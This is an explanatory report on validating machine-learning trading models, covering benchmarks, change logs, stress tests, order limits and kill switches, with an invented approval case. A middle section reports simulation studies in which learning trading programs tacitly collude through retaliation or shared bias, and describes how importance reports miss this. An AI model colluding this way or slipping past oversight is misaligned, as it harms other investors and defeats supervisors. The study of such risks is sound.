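A validator can check a claim that a model ignores a feature by changing that input and running the model again. If the model is a tree ensemble, the validator can also search every tree for splits on the feature. If there are none, the feature cannot affect any forecast. A neural network usually gives every input some weight, so the validator has to vary the feature across its whole plausible range for many stocks. Neither test rules out indirect use. For example, a model that ignores company size can still favour small companies through their wide spreads.

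To examine the economic reasoning, the validator can train an interpretable benchmark, such as a linear regression or a model with one curve per feature, on the same features, labels and dates. The validator compares the accuracy of the two models and lists the stocks that only the complex model would buy. If the list is short, a readable formula reproduces most of the portfolio, and the firm mainly has to justify the stocks on the list. The benchmark is a guide to the complex model but doesn't explain it, because the two models could pick the same stock for different reasons.

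A readable formula can also fit a coincidence, so the validator needs results from after the developer finished the model, because nobody could have tuned the model to them. The firm can get these from a shadow run, in which the model makes live forecasts but the firm doesn't trade on them. A few months of forecasts can't prove that a weak signal is real, but they can expose a serious error in the backtest. If leaked data had raised the backtest correlation between forecasts and returns to 0.20, about 100 independent live observations would be enough to show that the live correlation was much lower.

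### How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

In the study by Gu and colleagues, a model that allowed curved effects but no interactions between features had about half the out-of-sample R-squared of the best network. The difference in how often the two models would predict the direction of a return correctly is tiny. If forecasts and returns follow bell curves, the simpler model would be right about 51.4% of the time and the network about 52.0%. *Trader-Company Method* (2020) puts typical accuracy for the direction of a single stock even lower, at no more than 51%.

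Small differences in accuracy can still matter for profit. The three-feature regression in the same study would have been right about 51.3% of the time, yet its portfolio had less than half the network's Sharpe ratio. But complex models may not keep their advantage. The boosted-tree currency model's lead over a regression almost vanished in the test period.

Explainable boosting machines are interpretable models that use boosting to fit a curve for each feature, and a developer can add interactions between chosen pairs of features. *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* (2021) describes them as comparable in accuracy to random forests and ordinary boosted trees, though that comparison is not specific to stock returns. The stock-ranking model has four features and six possible pairs, so ten charts would show the whole formula. A model with 1,000 features has too many pairs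 for anyone to inspect.

The forecast horizon also matters. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* attributes its network's loss of accuracy at short horizons to the readable signals, which use up capacity needed to forecast returns. The stock-ranking model forecasts only 20 trading days ahead, so its developer should expect to lose some accuracy by making it interpretable.

### Checking changes and unfamiliar conditions

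A change log is reliable only if it describes the model that is actually trading. The firm can ensure this by computing a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the model file changes. The log should record fingerprints of the model, the program code and the training data, and who approved each of them. If the live model's fingerprint differs from the approved one, the validator runs both versions on the same stocks and counts how many orders differ. The importance scores may then help explain why the orders differ.

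For a stress scenario, the validator feeds data from a past crisis, or invented data, into the whole trading system and records the orders. The test has to include the fixed rules that turn forecasts into orders. A rule that reduces positions in volatile stocks may limit the damage from a bad forecast, but it could also make the firm sell everything at once.

Tree ensembles need this test because they stop responding to a feature beyond their last split on it. If the highest spread threshold in any tree is 0.8%, the model gives the same forecast to a stock with a spread of 0.9% and an otherwise identical one with a spread of 9%. A linear regression keeps extrapolating and may forecast an absurdly large return. Replaying a past crisis is also limited, because the recorded prices do not react to the firm's orders as live prices would.

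### Controlling and stopping orders

Pre-trade limits are checks that software applies just before an order leaves the firm. If a stock trades at €50 and the price limit is 5%, the software rejects an order to buy at €55. Other limits cap the size of an order or the number of messages per second. These limits work regardless of how the model made its forecast, so they are especially useful when nobody fully understands the model. They should be kept in separate code that retraining cannot alter. The firm also needs limits on its total orders, because a faulty program could send a thousand small orders that each pass the individual checks.

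Order monitoring looks for patterns that a check on single orders would miss. For example, a program might repeatedly place large buy orders, sell at the higher price that results, and cancel the buy orders before anyone accepts them. The records should link each order to the forecast, sizing rule and position limit behind it, so investigators can find which part of the system caused the pattern.

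The firm must also be able to stop trading. RTS 6 requires a function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports on British interest in such controls. Cancelling orders doesn't remove the positions a firm already holds, so the firm also needs a plan for closing them. If many firms stop at once, those that still need to trade may find few buyers or sellers.

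### When trading programs learn to collude

Importance scores are weakest as evidence about market conduct because some harm comes from interactions between different firms' programs. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered in November what could happen when AI agents at different institutions respond to similar information. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that agents trained on similar data may share errors. Markets may not be able to absorb shared errors as they often absorb the mistakes of many independent traders.

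*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which such interaction causes harm without any communication. In the main experiments, two programs trade a new asset each period, and both receive its end-of-period value before trading. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Price-sensitive investors buy more when the price falls below the asset's average value. A market maker sees the combined orders of the programs and noise traders and sets the price.

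The programs use reinforcement learning, which means they learn from the profits of their own trades. Each has three inputs: the current asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. For every combination of inputs, it keeps an estimate of how profitable each of 15 order sizes would be. At first it mostly tries sizes at random, and later it increasingly repeats those with the highest estimates. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods.

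The researchers compared the programs' profits with two benchmarks. Under competition, each trader maximises its own profit in the current period. A cartel would maximise the traders' joint profit by placing smaller orders, which move the price less. With many price-sensitive investors and little noise, the programs' profits were about 75% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, which put them roughly 10% above the competitive level. Each program earned about 54 units on average, and the price-sensitive investors lost about 108.

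To find out what kept the orders small, Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for one period. It earned more in that period, but in the next one both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The response then faded. When the researchers removed the previous price from the inputs, the programs could no longer learn this retaliation, and the extra profits disappeared.

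When there was a lot of noise, the programs did not retaliate but still earned more than they would have under competition. A large order loses heavily if noise traders happen to trade in the same direction, and the program then rarely tries that size again. If the order does well by chance, the program overestimates its value but keeps using it and eventually corrects the estimate. Both programs therefore end up underestimating the value of large orders. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and call retaliation "artificial intelligence". Both mechanisms made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

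An importance report could easily miss the noisy-market version of collusion. In the theory behind the simulation, competitive traders and traders with this bias both multiply the difference between the asset's current and average value by a fixed number. With two traders and many price-sensitive investors, a full cartel's multiplier is about three quarters of the competitive one. The current value gets 100% of the importance in each case, even though the market outcomes differ. In the low-noise version, the previous price would have some importance because retaliation depends on it, but many ordinary strategies, including momentum, also use past prices. Limits on order size would not help, since colluding traders place smaller orders than competitive ones.

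A better test is to force a program to deviate and watch how the others respond. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, did this with ten pairs of programs that each had to sell 100 units in ten steps. Each program saw only prices and its own past trades, not the other's orders. All the pairs achieved lower trading costs than under competition. When the researchers forced one program to make a first trade that would otherwise have been profitable, the other sold faster in the next few steps. In all 10,000 cases tested, this response cost the first program more than it had gained. The simulation had almost no random price movement, which makes another trader's behaviour much easier to detect than in a real market.

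A firm can run this test against copies of its own program. To test how rival programs interact, a supervisor would have to obtain them from several firms and run them together.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say that no agreement exists. His objection to the word is reasonable and may matter in court, but the simulated harm to other traders is the same under any name. Goldstein (2026) notes that the usual way of detecting human collusion looks for communication or shared intent, so it would miss these programs. He also presents later simulations in which programs that plan ahead create price bubbles together and then cause a crash by selling.

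The results show that trading programs can collude, but not how common this is. The simulated market had fixed rules and two to nine learning traders, and collusion generally weakened as their number grew. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, although trading firms also train programs in simulated markets. The remedy is not obvious, because Dou and colleagues warn that restricting a program's memory could prevent retaliation but worsen the bias against large orders.

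The stock-ranking model does not learn from the profits of its own trades, so these results do not apply to it directly. They could apply to a separate program that decides how to execute the model's orders. Dou and colleagues describe their programs as doing this job after a research team has produced the trading signal. A firm could therefore submit a flawless importance report on its forecasts that does not cover the execution program, where the risk of collusion lies.

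### Interpretable models, safeguards or accountability

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining opaque models tends to perpetuate bad practice and can lead to catastrophic harm. She recommends building interpretable models instead, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly argues that opaque models may never be necessary for high-stakes decisions, where even one error could be too many.

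By that standard, a single stock forecast is a low-stakes decision. Even a good model gets nearly half of its forecasts wrong, and the firm spreads its money over 100 positions. The stakes are much higher for the whole trading system, which could lose a large sum or disturb a market. An interpretable forecast would not remove all of that danger, since someone could read the colluding traders' one-line formula without noticing that its multiplier was too small. Rudin's argument is strongest when an interpretable model performs about as well as the opaque one, because the firm then loses little performance by using it.

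Pérez-Cruz and colleagues of the Financial Stability Institute would restrict their proposed exception to opaque models that have a limited shortfall in explainability and perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. They suggest that developers show the better performance by comparing the models in various scenarios. They also want safeguards such as frequent stability tests, including by outsiders, continuous monitoring of outputs, and circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions. For the most important uses, firms should be ready to abandon a model quickly if it proves flawed.

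Other officials have questioned how much protection comes from a human in the loop, a person who reviews or approves an AI system's decisions. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. This makes sense for fast trading, where nobody could approve each order in time. A person could check the 100 monthly positions of the stock-ranking model, but the experiments by Kaur and colleagues suggest that people often explain away strange results. Making a named manager accountable gives that manager a reason to demand good tests, but the manager still needs to know which tests to demand.

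For trading models, the approach of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues is the most practical if the safeguards cover orders as well as explanations. Its weakness is the performance condition, because returns are so noisy that it may be impossible to show that a model is better even when it is.

### Reviewing one application

This application and its numbers are invented. A firm asks its validator to approve the stock-ranking model, a boosted ensemble of 300 trees, for buying about €2 million of each of 50 stocks and selling another 50 short. The firm calls this a momentum strategy and submits a SHAP chart in which the two momentum features account for 60% of total importance. It also claims that the model beats simpler ones, has not changed since submission, works in stressed markets and does not disrupt trading.

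The validator chooses the test period after receiving the final model and counts how many of the 50 purchases change when a feature is shuffled. This measure does not use returns, so market luck cannot affect it. Shuffling both momentum features together changes 34 purchases, compared with 15 for volatility and 12 for the spread. Momentum also ranks first in all 60 retrained versions, so the validator accepts that the model relies mainly on momentum. But a chart of the forecasts shows that among the most volatile stocks, higher momentum lowers the forecast. The firm had not noticed this, so its description of the strategy is incomplete.

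The validator trains a benchmark model with one curve per feature and an interaction between momentum and volatility. On average, this model selects 41 of the same 50 stocks. The other nine have an average spread of 0.6%, compared with 0.2% for the 41, and the firm has no written reason for buying them.

Over ten test years, the boosted model has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8 after costs, and the benchmark has 0.7. The correlation between the two portfolios' returns is 0.8. An approximate formula gives the uncertainty:

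standard error of the difference between two Sharpe ratios = √(2 × (1 − correlation) ÷ number of years)

The standard error is √(0.4 ÷ 10) = 0.2, so the boosted model's lead of 0.1 is half a standard error. It would take 160 years of data for a lead of that size to reach two standard errors. The firm has not shown that its model is better, though no realistic test could have shown it.

The change log fails too. The fingerprint of the live model does not match the submitted file because a developer retrained the model a week later without logging it. The two versions agree on 46 of 50 purchases, which is within the normal variation between retrainings. The change did little harm, but the firm's controls did not detect it.

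For the stress scenario, the validator sets every stock's spread to 2%. The highest spread threshold in any tree is 0.8%, so the model's output is the same for any spread above that level if the other inputs are unchanged. In one month, the model trades stock worth 60% of the portfolio. Each trade costs about half the spread, so trading costs 0.6% of the portfolio that month, compared with 0.06% if every spread were 0.2%. The SHAP chart did not reveal this problem because the data behind it contained hardly any spreads as wide as 2%.

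Finally, the validator examines a year of simulated orders. The firm's limit of €5 million per order never blocks any of them, yet a €2 million order in one of the smaller stocks equals 25% of that stock's usual daily trading and could easily move the price. In the validator's test, the stop function cancels orders at the exchange but not those still waiting at a broker. The program that executes the orders follows a fixed schedule and does not learn, so the validator does not test it for collusion.

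On these results, Rudin's argument favours the benchmark, and the firm does not qualify for the exception that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose. The validator could reasonably reject the application. They decide to approve it because the two models mostly buy the same stocks and tighter controls can limit the remaining risks. The approval has seven conditions:

1. The firm corrects its description of how the model treats volatile stocks and withdraws the claim that it beats simpler models.
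2. It halves any position that the benchmark would not also take.
3. Software checks the model's fingerprint before each monthly trade. A new version needs approval if more than 10 of its 50 purchases differ from those of the approved version on the same data.
4. A fixed rule blocks new positions in stocks with spreads above 0.8%.
5. The firm trades no more than 5% of a stock's usual daily volume in a day. The €2 million order would therefore take five days.
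6. Trading cannot begin until the stop function also cancels orders at the broker and the firm has a plan for closing its positions.
7. The firm must seek new approval, including a forced-deviation test, before it uses an execution program that learns from its own trades.

The approval lasts for one year. Another year of returns will not show which model is better, so the next review will cover how often the limits blocked an order and whether the two models disagree about more stocks than they do now.
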